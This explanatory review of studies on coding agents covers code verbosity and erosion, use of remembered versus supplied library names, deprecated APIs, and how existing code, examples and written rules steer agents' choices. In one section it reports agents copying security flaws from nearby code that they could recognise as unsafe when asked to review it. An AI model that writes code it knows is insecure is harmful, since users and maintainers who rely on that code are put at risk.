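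In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. By the end it handled seven command-line options with seven near-identical pairs of branches, though a short helper function could have handled them all.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the agents, since the researchers based their patterns partly on wasteful code they had seen agents write, and the human repositories were written for different problems. But *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) measured redundancy separately, in pull requests, and found an average score of 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. The evidence for too little reuse is therefore stronger than the evidence for too much abstraction. An agent can also do both, for example by adding a needless wrapper to a small fix and repeatedly extending the same function as a program grows.

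Instructions reduce these habits considerably. Orlanski and colleagues tried a prompt that warned against, among other things, abnormal defensive checks, trivial wrappers and "extra comments that a human wouldn't add".

| Model | Verbosity, without and with the prompt | Erosion, without and with | Stages passed, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.46, 0.31 | 0.64, 0.42 | 11.2%, 11.2% |
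| GPT-5.4 | 0.33, 0.24 | 0.51, 0.28 | 10.7%, 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.32, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.21 | 14.8%, 9.2% |

GPT-5.5 went from passing 29 of the 196 stages to passing 18, so the cleaner code may have been less correct. Each setting was run only once, so the smaller change for GPT-5.4 could easily be chance. The prompt also mostly failed to stop the code from getting worse as the agents extended it. Another option is to give agents feedback as they work. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), the harness measured the complexity of each function an agent had changed and reported it before the next turn. The agents reworked most of the reported functions, and erosion fell.

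### The human average and one project's style

All these comparisons use human code in general as the standard, but human programmers do not agree on one style. Mokhova and colleagues had 73 experts compare pairs of code snippets and rate their preferences from 0 to 5, with three experts rating each pair. Two experts rating the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, and by 1.93 when the snippets differed in commenting.

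Verbosity also varies between projects. The human repositories that Orlanski and colleagues measured averaged 0.19, but the web framework Flask scored 0.11 and Transformers, a library of AI models, scored 0.45. Transformers scores high because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models and repeats much of the code between them. An agent that merged the repeated code would bring the library closer to the human average but further from its own style.

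Error handling can go wrong in the same way. In this invented example, a project raises its own error when a task is missing, and a shared handler turns that error into a "not found" response.

```python
# Before: the project's idiom
def load_task(task_id):
    task = db.find_task(task_id)
    if task is None:
        raise TaskNotFound(task_id)
    return task

# After: a generic replacement
def load_task(task_id):
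    try:
        return db.find_task(task_id)
    except Exception as e:
        logger.error(f"Failed to load task: {e}")
        return None
```

Many programmers write code like the second version, and it passes any test that only looks up existing tasks. In this project, though, it bypasses the shared handler and returns `None` both when the task is missing and when the database is down, so the calling code cannot distinguish the two. The apparent difference in style therefore changes the program's behavior. OpenAI also addresses this case in its prompt text for GPT-5.3-Codex, where it asks the model to follow the codebase's existing patterns and helpers and to give a reason for any departure.

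Measuring how often agents depart from a project's conventions requires evidence from individual projects. The study by Wang, Jiang and colleagues doesn't provide this, because the repositories behind its Python tasks had no specific style requirements. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) comes closer because it examines pull requests that agents submitted on GitHub. Much of the revision work came from differences between what the agents wrote and what the teams expected, rather than from functional errors. Missing documentation (29.0%) was a more common reason for revision than missing tests (16.4%). But a reviewer who asks for documentation may be applying a general standard rather than a convention of that project.

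Some benchmarks directly measure whether coding agents follow a project's written contribution rules. To test unwritten conventions, researchers could choose a project whose error-handling idiom differs from the agent's default, have the agent write new functions, and count how many follow the project's idiom.

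## Remembered library interfaces against the names supplied

A library's application programming interface, or API, is the set of functions, classes and parameters available to other programs. Models learn the APIs of popular libraries in training, but a project may use a version in which some names have changed. An outdated name often makes the code fail, so tests can catch the mistake, whereas a model's default ID format or comment style is usually one of several that would work.

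### A familiar library under new names

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, studied this with Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. The task was to move two web applications from version 1 of Pydantic to version 2, and 79 tests checked the result. The researchers also built a copy of the task in which the library behaved the same but had new names. For example, `pydantic` became `valirex` and the class `BaseModel` became `RexBase`.

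Both tasks were closed-book, so the model received a description of the task but no files or tools. With the real names, 32 of 36 trials passed the same 53 tests. With the new names, 66 of 70 trials passed the same 24 tests, across seven model families (Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku count as two). Those 24 tests covered ordinary application wiring, while the others depended on the renamed rules for validation, settings and configuration.

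The models had no source code where they could look up the new names. The drop from 53 tests to 24 therefore suggests how much of the first score came from remembering Pydantic, but it does not show whether a model would use a remembered name when its context supplies a different one.

The agreement between models is also weaker evidence of a shared memory than it seems. In describing a related experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues note that heavily renamed code often fails to import, and that all such failures get the same score. If an import error stops most of the tests from running, very different mistakes can leave the same 24 tests passing.

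They also gave a version of the task to agents with tools, after adding irrelevant code to the files. Codex completed 2 of 3 trials with the new names and 2 of 6 with the real ones, while Claude completed 0 of 3 and 1 of 6. These results show that an agent can complete the renamed task when it can read the files, but there were too few trials to compare the two conditions.

The related experiment comes closer to a direct conflict between memory and context. Mohammadi and colleagues renamed 5, 10 or all 19 of a set of Pydantic names. Over 52 trials, they recorded whether the model used the new names. If `BaseModel` had been renamed `RexBase`, code that used only `RexBase` counted as correct. The model could also use only the old name, use both, or invent a third, such as `RexModel`.

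| Names replaced | Only the new name | Both names | Only the old name, or an invented one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 8% | 62% |
| 10 | 18% | 35% | 47% |
| 19 | 18% | 39% | 43% |

The last column is the remainder after the other two. Invented names appeared only with more than five replacements, so the 62% in the first row should all be old names. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that the model first uses the name it remembers instead of the one supplied, then starts mixing old and new names in the same file.

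The strength of this evidence depends on what the models received. The appendix on this experiment refers to a "supplied name" but does not include the prompt or specify whether the models had files or tools. They must have received at least some of the new names, since they could hardly have guessed `RexBase`. If they received all of them, they failed to use correct information most of the time, but if they received only a few, many of the errors were the best guesses available.

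The three rows may also differ in which names changed. In some trials the researchers replaced the most central names first, so the five names replaced were not a typical sample of the 19. In the others they chose names at random. With about 17 trials per row on average, the rise in mixed use is clearer than the fall in correct use.

### Libraries with nothing to remember

Models did far better with libraries invented for the experiment. Mohammadi and colleagues created four, one each in Rust, Go, Python and JavaScript, and wrote a migration with 12 automatically checked requirements for each. In the migration for Kestrix, the Python library, `Schema` becomes `kestrix.Model` and `strict = True` becomes `mode = 'strict'`.

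In 154 closed-book trials, no model met any of the 12 requirements. When the prompt included the change log and the source files, 299 of 300 trials met at least 9 requirements, and 213 met all 12. In the remaining trial, the model wrote prose instead of files.

The researchers treat this mainly as a calibration, because a model should be able to follow rules in its prompt. The checks test for particular changes in each file, so a model can pass many of them by copying from the change log. Still, the result shows that an unfamiliar name is not in itself hard to use.

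It can also help models when an unfamiliar library resembles something they know. A fifth invented library, Flareforge, handles errors in a way common in the languages Rust and Elm. When given no files, five model families most often met 3 of its 12 requirements by analogy.

Mohammadi and colleagues explain these results with a quantity they call coherence debt, the number of facts an edit needs that the model has from neither source:

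*D* = |*C* \ (*R* ∪ *K*)|

*C* is the set of facts the edit needs, *R* the facts in the context and *K* the facts the model remembers. *D* is the number of facts in *C* that are in neither *R* nor *K*. If an edit needs six facts, the context contains three and the model remembers two of the others, *D* is 1. The invented libraries fit this well, since *D* falls to zero and the models succeed when the prompt includes the rules.

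The formula does not account for remembered facts that are wrong. If the context contains `RexBase`, *D* is zero for that name even if the model then writes `BaseModel`. The paper acknowledges that the measure cannot settle conflicts when it discusses written standards that contradict existing code.

Memory therefore seems to interfere most when a task resembles something the model knows. But familiarity isn't the only difference between the Pydantic and invented-library experiments, because only the invented libraries were tested with the full rules and source in the prompt.

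Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SE-Bench*, tested the missing combination, a familiar library with new names and matching documentation. They replaced the names of 268 NumPy functions with nonsense, so that `numpy.mean` became `zwc.kocito`, and updated the documentation. On tasks that needed one function, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 0% without the documentation and 85.3% with the relevant parts of it. With ordinary NumPy it scored over 90%.

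Most of the remaining gap came from calls such as `zwc.mean`, which attach the old function name to the new package. In these calls, the model wrote the function name it remembered even though the correct one was in its context.

The 85.3% figure makes the problem look smaller than it is, because a task counted as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded. A model that solves a task on 3% of attempts has an 86% chance of solving it at least once in 64.

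### Old and new versions of real libraries

Real libraries create the same conflict when their maintainers rename a function, change its parameters or deprecate it. A deprecated function usually still works, but the maintainers advise against using it and may remove it later. Old calls stay in public code for a long time. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites one study in which programmers eventually replaced only 22% of deprecated calls, and another in which 37.4% of GPT-3.5's predicted API calls were deprecated.

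Much newer models still have a milder form of the problem. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Without tools, the models had to fill in a missing call in real code, identify a function from its description, or recall a function's full signature (its parameters and their default values).

GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3 out of 100 on APIs that stayed the same across versions and 86.1 on those that changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 and 82.4. The gap was widest for the most recent library versions, perhaps because less public code uses them. Letting three of the models reason before answering raised their scores, but the gap still widened at the same rate from one PyTorch release to the next.

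Cipollone and colleagues added information to the code-completion task in steps to find out what helps. A description of the needed function, with the function's name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Adding the library's version number brought no further gain. The number changed some of the models' answers, but the models had learned too little about the versions to benefit.

The description in the first step contained neither the function's name nor its signature, so the gain shows that models benefit from knowing what a call should do. The paper presents this step as evidence for documentation, but the result does not show that documentation corrects a wrong memory.

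Errors also differed between functions and parameters. When choosing a function, models almost never picked one that exists only in other versions of the library. Most mistakes were either the wrong function from the requested version or a name that had never existed in any version. When recalling signatures, models generally gave parameters from another version in 6–14% of cases.

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether code written for a stated library version runs. Its 328 Python problems cover documented changes in 26 libraries, mostly in versions that the models had probably seen in training. One problem was to draw a violin plot with version 0.13.0 of the charting library Seaborn. GPT-4o-mini set the smoothing width with the deprecated parameter `bw` instead of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. The leading models of the time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1,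 solved 48–51% of the problems.

Some of those failures could be ordinary programming mistakes rather than confusion about library versions. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) separates the two better by running each solution with both an older and a newer set of libraries. Its benchmark leaves out every task whose solution worked with both, since it cannot reveal version confusion.

### How far documentation helps

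Documentation helps considerably but does not prevent every failure. When Misra and colleagues added a search over the libraries' documentation, GPT-4.1 solved 58.5% of the problems, up from 48.5%. The search found only about half of the relevant documents, so many of the remaining failures may come from missing information.

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, removed that uncertainty by putting the right documentation in the prompt. They collected 270 Python library updates released after December 2023 and asked 11 models, all trained on older data, to write a short example of each.

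With only a short description of the change, 75% of the examples made some use of the updated API, and 43% of those ran. With the full documentation, 93% made some use of it, and 66% of those ran. Multiplying each pair of figures, the share of all examples that both used the update and ran rose from roughly 32% to 62%. Asking the models to reason first and then check their code against the documentation raised the share of examples using the update that ran from 66% to about 74%.

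Even with the documentation and the self-check, 195 examples made no use of the update. The paper's results for each model imply that 173 of these involved an existing function that had changed, usually in its parameters, while 19 involved a new function. Only 3 involved a deprecated function with a recommended replacement, out of 495 attempts. Documentation thus nearly eliminated this failure when one function replaced another, but was less effective when a familiar function kept its name and changed in detail.

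Of the 195 failures, 16% used only the old API and 12% mixed old and new, both clear signs of old habits. Another 42% left out the update altogether, which is harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini ignored the documentation for NumPy's new `unique_values` and called the older `unique`, which looks like a remembered habit. A model that omits a new parameter, however, may not have needed it for its example.

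Ashik and colleagues found that when updated code failed to run, 48% of the failures had nothing to do with the update, and many were syntax errors. Outdated memory was therefore not the only cause. The models were old and mostly small, so current ones may use documentation more reliably.

### Errors as a source of current facts

An agent can also learn that its memory of a library interface is wrong by compiling or running the code. In *Generative Compilation*, Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) asked models to write small Rust command-line programs, each of which required a recently changed library function. In one condition, the harness returned the compiler's error messages and let the model try again, up to 15 times.

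| Model | Correct without compiler feedback | Correct with feedback after each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 35.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 26.7% | 78.3% |

Some of this gain must come from fixing errors unrelated to the API change, because Rust's compiler is strict about many other things. Feedback also helps in Python, which has no such compiler. After Misra and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 the error from a failed test, its success rate on separate hidden tests rose from 48.5% to 63.4%.

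Errors can correct a model only when the old call fails. Cipollone and colleagues argue that an agent looks up documentation only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge, and a familiar function that still works does not reveal one. In tests by Misra and colleagues, coding agents with internet and terminal access did not do much better than models alone. Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 48.8% of the problems, the same as the model by itself. Developers who want to keep deprecated calls out of a project can write tests that explicitly reject them, as the violin plot test did with `bw`.

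## Existing code against default choices: a controlled experiment

Numeric and string IDs both work, so an agent that departs from a project's ID format gets no error. In an October 2026 study, Zhu and colleagues tested what agents do when more than one option works like this. They ran 5,625 trials with four agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in Codex CLI. Each trial was a new session on a fresh copy of a repository, and every combination of agent, choice and condition had 15 trials.

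### Six choices that the tests leave open

Most of the trials used a small task manager that the researchers wrote in Python with Flask. It stores projects and the tasks that belong to them. Tasks and projects each have three endpoints, for creating, updating and listing them, and each endpoint has its own file. The agent had to add an endpoint that returns a single task.

Zhu and colleagues picked six choices that can come up in this job, each with two acceptable options. Hidden tests checked that the new endpoint worked, and either option could pass. A separate program then identified which option the agent had used. Some outputs used both options or neither, and the researchers left these out of the adoption rate, the share of outputs that use a given option.

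To measure the agents' default choices, the researchers deleted all six endpoint files but kept the database setup and the definitions of tasks and projects. In a second stage, they restored the files and, in one condition, made all six use the option the agents had not chosen by default.

| Choice | Default | Other option | Runs using the default when there were no endpoints | Runs using the other option when all six endpoints did |
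|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID format | `1` | `"1"` | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Field names | `project_id` | `projectId` | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Response format | Fields at the top level ("flat") | Fields inside a `data` key (an "envelope") | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Name of a yes/no field | `completed` | `is_completed` | 60 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| Missing task | Return a 404 error directly | Raise `NotFound` for a shared handler | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
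| Priority labels | Look the label up in a dictionary | Chain of `if` and `elif` | 59 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

When all six endpoints used the other option, the agents followed them in 359 of 360 runs, as often as they had chosen the default when there were no endpoints to copy. The one exception in each stage was a run by Sonnet. Use of the dictionary lookup fell from 59 of 60 runs to none.

A near-perfect score in an empty repository therefore shows only how consistently a model picks one option when nothing points to the other. Even a weak preference can produce that score, so the score is poor evidence of how hard the default is to change.

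These defaults are also specific to this task. The remaining files still stored the task ID as an integer and used the name `project_id`, so the agents had some evidence for the simpler options. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured choices made when relevant endpoint examples were absent, not a preference that a model has in every context.

The two stages ran under different execution settings, but that is unlikely to explain the reversal, because changing the endpoints within the second stage was enough to change the result. In that stage, agents wrote the default in all 360 runs when every endpoint used it.

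### When the existing files disagree

Real repositories are often less uniform, so Zhu and colleagues also tested mixed ones. For each pair, they chose one option in advance as the "alternative" and put it in one, two or all three of the task files, while the project files kept the other option. The alternative is the non-default option in five of the pairs, but for priority labels it is the dictionary lookup, which turned out to be the default.

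| Alternative | In one task file | In two task files | In all three task files |
|---|---|---|---|
| String IDs | 13 of 59 | 49 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| `projectId` | 7 of 60 | 36 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Envelope | 0 of 60 | 4 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
| `is_completed` | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Raising `NotFound` | 27 of 60 | 42 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Dictionary lookup | 27 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
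| All six | 21% | 49% | 96% |

Adoption was 0% when no task file used the alternative. It never fell as more task files used the alternative in any of the 24 combinations of agent and choice, but the number of files needed to raise it varied widely. Agents almost never wrote `is_completed` when fewer than three task files used it, and always wrote it when all three did. The envelope was the only alternative that agents sometimes didn't use even when all three task files did. All 13 of those runs came from the two Claude agents, which used the envelope in 17 of 30 runs, while the GPT agents used it every time.

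The agent that followed a single example most often varied by convention. When one task file returned string IDs, Sonnet also returned them in 10 of 15 runs and GPT-6 Sol in only 1. When one task file used a dictionary, GPT-6 Sol used one in 12 of 15 runs and Sonnet in 4. A team therefore cannot assume that an agent that follows one of its conventions after seeing a single example will do the same with the others.

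In a mixed repository, the files that still use the default also serve as precedent for it, so the percentages in the bottom row do not measure the strength of the defaults alone.

### Code for the same resource and for a similar one

Zhu and colleagues call the task endpoints local files because they handle the same resource as the new endpoint. They call the project endpoints sibling-resource files because those endpoints do the same jobs for another resource. To compare the two, the researchers reversed the mixed repositories so that the project files used the alternative and the task files used the opposite option.

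The project files had hardly any effect. When all three used the alternative and the task files did not, the agents adopted it in 13 of 360 runs. When the task files used it and the project files did not, the agents adopted it in 347 of 360. Using the alternative in only one or two project files never changed an agent's choice.

Seven of the 13 runs involved priority labels. The task files for these labels used `if` and `elif`, while the project's sibling-resource files and the default both favoured a dictionary. The agents still followed the task files in 53 of 60 runs.

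In all 45 of Sonnet's runs where some project files returned string IDs, the contents of project files appeared in its context, so Sonnet had not simply missed the files. In 22 of the 45, Sonnet explicitly discussed the conflict between the two formats and still used numbers.

Sibling files did help when they agreed with the task files. Sonnet used the envelope in 8 of 15 runs when only the task files had it and in all 15 when the sibling files had it too. Opus went from 9 to 15.

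This behavior is sensible in many codebases, since a client that reads several task endpoints benefits more from a consistent task format than from one shared across resources. But a project may intend a convention to apply everywhere, and a partly migrated codebase can look just like the one in this experiment. If a team has moved its project endpoints to string IDs but not yet its task endpoints, an agent that adds a task endpoint will most likely use the old format.

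The comparison cannot separate the effect of how closely a file is related to the new endpoint from the effect of where the file is, because local and sibling files differed in both. The experiment also had no condition with project endpoints but no task endpoints, which is the situation an agent faces when it writes the first endpoint for a new resource. Sibling files might influence the agent much more in that case.

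### Moving one example to another file

In the mixed repositories, adding an example also changed which files contained examples. Zhu and colleagues therefore kept the number of examples fixed and moved them between the three task files. Each count below is the number of runs, out of 15, that used the alternative.

| Choice and agent | Create only | Update only | List only | Create and update | Create and list | Update and list |
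|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String IDs, Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 11 to 15 | 11 to 15 | 11 to 15 |
| String IDs, GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 15 |
| String IDs, Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 11 | 15 |
| `projectId`, Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 9 |

The placement of examples had a detectable effect on every model except Opus. For Sonnet, one field-name example in the list file had more effect than two in the other files. For GPT-6 Sol, moving one of two string-ID examples from the create file to the list file raised adoption from 0 to 15.

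In a model that only counted nearby patterns, like the early cache models, an example would have the same effect wherever it was placed. The paper does not explain why the list file matters so much. The most obvious explanation is that listing tasks and fetching one task are both read operations, so the list handler is the best template for the new endpoint, whereas the create and update handlers change data. Asking agents to add an endpoint that archives a task would test this. If similarity explains the effect, the update file should have the most influence.

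The 21% adoption rate for one local file also depends on which files the researchers chose. In the mixed repositories for string IDs, the single example was in the list file, where an example influenced Sonnet most. If it had been in the create file, Sonnet would probably have adopted string IDs in about 1 run instead of 10.

### A written rule against an example

Zhu and colleagues next tested whether the task description could override the existing code. They tested two agents on two coding choices, with string IDs as the target for one and an envelope as the target for the other. All six existing endpoints did the opposite, as did the agents by default. A run succeeded only if it passed the hidden tests and used the target.

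One group of runs received a written rule to use string IDs in the new endpoint, with a statement that this rule took precedence over the existing handlers. Another received a code example, such as `"id": str(task.id)`, with no statement of priority. A third group received both, and a control group received neither.

| Guidance | String IDs, Sonnet 4.6 | String IDs, GPT-6 Sol | Envelope, Sonnet 4.6 | Envelope, GPT-6 Sol | Total |
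|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 60 |
| Example | 0 | 15 | 8 | 15 | 38 of 60 |
| Rule | 15 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 59 of 60 |
| Rule and example | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 60 of 60 |

The total of 38 combines sharply different results for the agents. GPT-6 Sol followed the example every time, while Sonnet never followed it for string IDs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents treat an example as one more precedent to weigh against the repository's code. That explanation does not fit the earlier runs very well. Sonnet followed a single list file with string IDs in 10 of 15 runs, but never followed a snippet in the task description. GPT-6 Sol ignored the single file in nearly every run and always followed the snippet.

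The two agents may have interpreted the snippet differently. A line of code with no explanation can be a request to write the code that way or a loose example of what an ID field looks like. GPT-6 Sol apparently treated it as a request and Sonnet, for IDs, as an example. A written rule is much less ambiguous.

The rule had two parts, the choice itself and a statement that it outranked existing code. No condition tested the choice alone, so the experiment cannot show how much the statement added. The statement may not be essential, since Xu and Wu found that agents usually follow rules in instruction files over contrary code even when the rules don't mention priority.

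The researchers also moved the rule from the task description to CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and the agents followed it in 60 of 60 runs in both places. The true rates could still differ by about six percentage points. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company trained that model to adhere closely to AGENTS.md, so a good result there is unsurprising. The agents received the rule as an instruction in both places, so this comparison does not test whether they would follow it if it appeared in tool output.

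OpenAI's advice for its newer models is consistent with these results. *Using GPT-6.2* recommends that developers describe the conventions the model's code should follow, such as reusing existing logic, but gives no measurements of how much this helps.

### Four open-source repositories

The task manager is small and was built for the experiment, so the researchers also ran trials on four open-source web applications to see whether the results held elsewhere: two in Python, one in Go and one in TypeScript. They rewrote the existing handlers to use one option or the other, then asked agents to add an endpoint. These trials covered only error handling and the response format.

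For error handling, all 945 working implementations that the researchers could classify followed the local handlers, regardless of the pattern in sibling-resource files. The researchers had not measured the agents' defaults in these repositories. But the local handlers returned errors directly in half of the trials and passed them to a shared handler in the other half, so in one half, following them meant going against any default the agents had.

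Of 417 working implementations, 355 (85%) matched the response format of the local handlers. This figure overstates the influence of precedent, because the local handlers were flat in about half of the trials, and a flat response was also the default in the task manager. All 207 implementations in those trials were flat. When the local handlers used an envelope, 148 of 210 implementations (70%) also used one.

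| Repository, with envelopes in all local handlers | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| FastAPI RealWorld (Python) | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| FastAPI Clean Example (Python) | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Go REST API (Go) | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| ExpressJS API (TypeScript) | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Sonnet never used the envelope in the Go project but used it in every run in the TypeScript project. The two projects differ in language, framework and layout, and the paper does not identify which of these caused the different results. GPT-6 Sol used the envelope in all 30 runs in the Go project, so nothing in the repository prevented an agent from using it.

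A rule in the instruction file worked where precedent had failed. The researchers made all the local handlers flat and added a rule to CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md asking for the envelope. Success rose from 0 of 120 runs without the rule to 117 of 120 with it. In the Go project, Sonnet used the envelope in all 15 runs, so the written rule outweighed the consistent local examples there.

All three failures were Sonnet runs in FastAPI RealWorld. Two kept the flat format, and the third used the envelope but failed a functional test.

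### How much the prompt contributed

In the second stage, which produced the result of 359 out of 360, the task description asked agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, though it did not mention IDs, envelopes or any other choice. Zhu and colleagues included this request because contribution guidelines often contain one. The code determined which option the agents used, but they may have followed it so closely because they were asked to.

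The open-source trials only partly remove this doubt. The paper describes them as giving, in substance, "no guidance about the choice", which rules out a hint about errors or envelopes. A general request to follow conventions would still fit that description, since the second-stage prompt did not name the choice either. The paper describes its prompts but does not print them in full, so it is unclear whether the open-source agents received that request.

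*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether agents copy security flaws from existing code. In 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects, the researchers removed part of a function and asked an agent to write it. Each task had two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere in the repository was secure and one in which it was insecure. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol read a similar function in another file. It added a bounds check, which stops a program from reading or writing outside the intended memory, only when that function had one.

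The researchers then varied what they added to the task prompt. For each of five agents, they calculated the share of runs in which the code compiled and did not have the flaw, and subtracted the share in insecure repositories from the share in secure ones.

| Addition to the prompt | Gap between secure and insecure repositories |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 percentage points |
| Follow the repository's structure and code style | 39 to 55 percentage points |
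| A warning about copying bugs, or a general security reminder | 11 to 32 percentage points |

Existing code therefore had a large effect even when the task prompt did not mention it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrote secure code in 91% of runs in the secure repositories and 42% in the insecure ones. Asking agents to follow the existing style widened the gap for every agent. Agents in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues would probably also have followed the existing endpoints often without being asked, but perhaps fewer than 359 times out of 360.

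The analogy is imperfect because secure and insecure code are not equally good options. An agent might also leave out a check because it infers from similar functions that other code has already checked the input. Every C and C++ repository contained similar code, either secure or insecure, so these tasks do not show what the agents would have written by default.

A second experiment by Sun and colleagues does include a baseline without existing code. Three agents wrote 96 new web applications, either alone or beside up to five finished, unrelated applications. With nothing added to the prompt, insecure existing applications lowered the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, while secure ones raised it by 4.4. Asking GLM 5.3 to follow the existing style doubled the drop caused by insecure applications, from 4.5 points to 9.0.

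These neighbours resemble the sibling-resource files in the task manager, except that there was no closer code. Their effect was small but in the same direction for all three agents, which suggests that sibling code has some influence when an agent has no local code to follow. The effect also depended on relevance, as insecure neighbours made little consistent difference when their kind of flaw could not occur in the new application.

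Agents' explanations of their own choices are weak evidence alone, but here they agree with the controlled comparison. When Sun and colleagues asked three agents why they had written flawed C and C++ code as they did, about 76% of the answers cited similar flawed code elsewhere. When asked instead to review what they had written, the agents found the flaw about 70% of the time, so they had often copied a pattern that they could recognise as unsafe.

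Even with nothing added to the task prompt, the experiment does not isolate the influence of existing code, because the harness's system prompt may include an instruction to follow existing conventions. OpenAI's recommended system prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex includes one, though that model is older than those in the experiments, and prompts for newer models may differ. To measure the effect of existing code alone, researchers would also have to remove such instructions from the system prompt. For people who use the standard harness, however, the combined effect is the one that matters.

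### Code that agents followed less often

Mohammadi and colleagues found that existing code had a much weaker effect. Their repository contained examples of ten choices, such as storing money as whole cents instead of decimal fractions, or including the time zone in timestamps. In each of ten trials, the agents wrote 12 new handlers, one after another. Without a written standard, they followed the code's examples in only 33% of 1,065 decisions.

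Some of those decisions may have matched the code only because the agent's default was the same, so the 33% figure may overstate the influence of precedent. Even 33% is far below 359 of 360, and several differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Zhu and colleagues asked the agents to follow conventions and gave them three handlers for the same resource, each a close template for the new one. Mohammadi and colleagues put the examples in existing modules that the agent could read, but it may not have read them or seen them as models for a new handler.

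Task order may also matter, because an agent that uses its default in the first handler can then treat that handler as precedent for the second. By the twelfth, most of the nearby examples could be its own. Scoring only the first handler in each trial would show whether this happened. The overall figure also combines all ten choices, so agents may have followed the code consistently on a few and ignored it on the rest, much as they did with the envelope.

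The tasks that Zhu and colleagues used also favoured precedent because an agent had to add just one endpoint to a repository with six short endpoint files, and could read all of them before it started. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied longer work in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, giving agents a series of requirements in real repositories and examining more than 3,000 turns. As the work went on, the agents explored less of the relevant code and reused less of their own earlier code, even though it was still in the workspace. By the fifth turn, 50.8% of the task series contained duplicated logic, while the share of tests passed had hardly changed.

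Ma and colleagues measured whether agents reuse code rather than whether they follow conventions, but both depend on the agent finding the existing code. If an agent never opens the three handlers that return IDs as strings, it can't copy them and will probably return the ID as a number.

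## Written rules that contradict the existing code

The written rule that Zhu and colleagues tested in the task manager came with a statement that it took precedence over the existing code. A project rule may only name a convention, such as using `print` for progress messages, without saying whether it overrides the code. If the team has since moved its code to `logging`, the rule and the code conflict, and the agent has no instruction on which to follow.

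### A style guide against working code

Mohammadi and colleagues built a repository with this kind of conflict. A file called STYLE.md set rules for ten engineering choices, and the existing modules contained examples of all ten. These examples contradicted four of the rules in some trials and all ten in others. Agents then wrote a series of handlers, and a program checked whether each choice matched STYLE.md, the existing code, both or neither.

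In all 39 trials, the agents followed the standard on every contested choice, in late handlers as consistently as in early ones. The trials covered three models in one harness and another agent in a second harness. No agent edited either source to remove the contradiction.

If STYLE.md had always described good practice, agents might have written the same code without it. So in some trials, the researchers made STYLE.md require the worse practice while the existing code showed the better one. The agents still followed STYLE.md. They stored money as decimal fractions, which can cause rounding errors, even though the existing code used whole cents.

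Another comparison added a condition with no standard. The score is the share of decisions in which the agent wrote the better form.

| What the agent had | Decisions scored | Better form |
|---|---|---|
| A standard that agreed with the code | 1,125 | 100% |
| Only code that showed the better form | 1,065 | 33% |
| A standard that required the worse form, and code that showed the better one | 1,195 | 0% |

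Each row comes from ten trials of 12 handlers, with ten choices in each handler. Decisions within one trial are not independent, so the 3,385 decisions are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent decisions would be. But every trial in the top row scored 100% and every trial in the bottom row scored 0%, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated standard is better than leaving it in place. For these ten choices, deletion raised the score from 0% to 33%, but a correct standard produced 100%.

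The task text probably made agents more likely to follow the written standard. The researchers discarded an early version of the no-standard condition because its tasks still instructed agents to reread STYLE.md, which was missing. The tasks in the other conditions presumably contained the same instruction, so agents that followed STYLE.md were partly following their task instructions. They might give less weight to a style guide they happened to find while exploring a repository.

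### Why agents followed the code less than in the task manager

Agents in the task manager almost always followed the existing endpoints when those were uniform, but here they followed the existing code in only 33% of decisions. Some of that 33% may only reflect the agents' defaults, so the other 67% is more informative. A decision counted only if the handler contained exactly one of the two forms, so in that 67% the agents wrote the worse form and apparently kept to their defaults, even though the existing code showed the better form.

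Zhu and colleagues told agents to follow existing conventions, but that instruction probably explains only a small part of the difference. In Sun and colleagues' C and C++ tasks, a similar instruction only moderately increased the influence of existing code.

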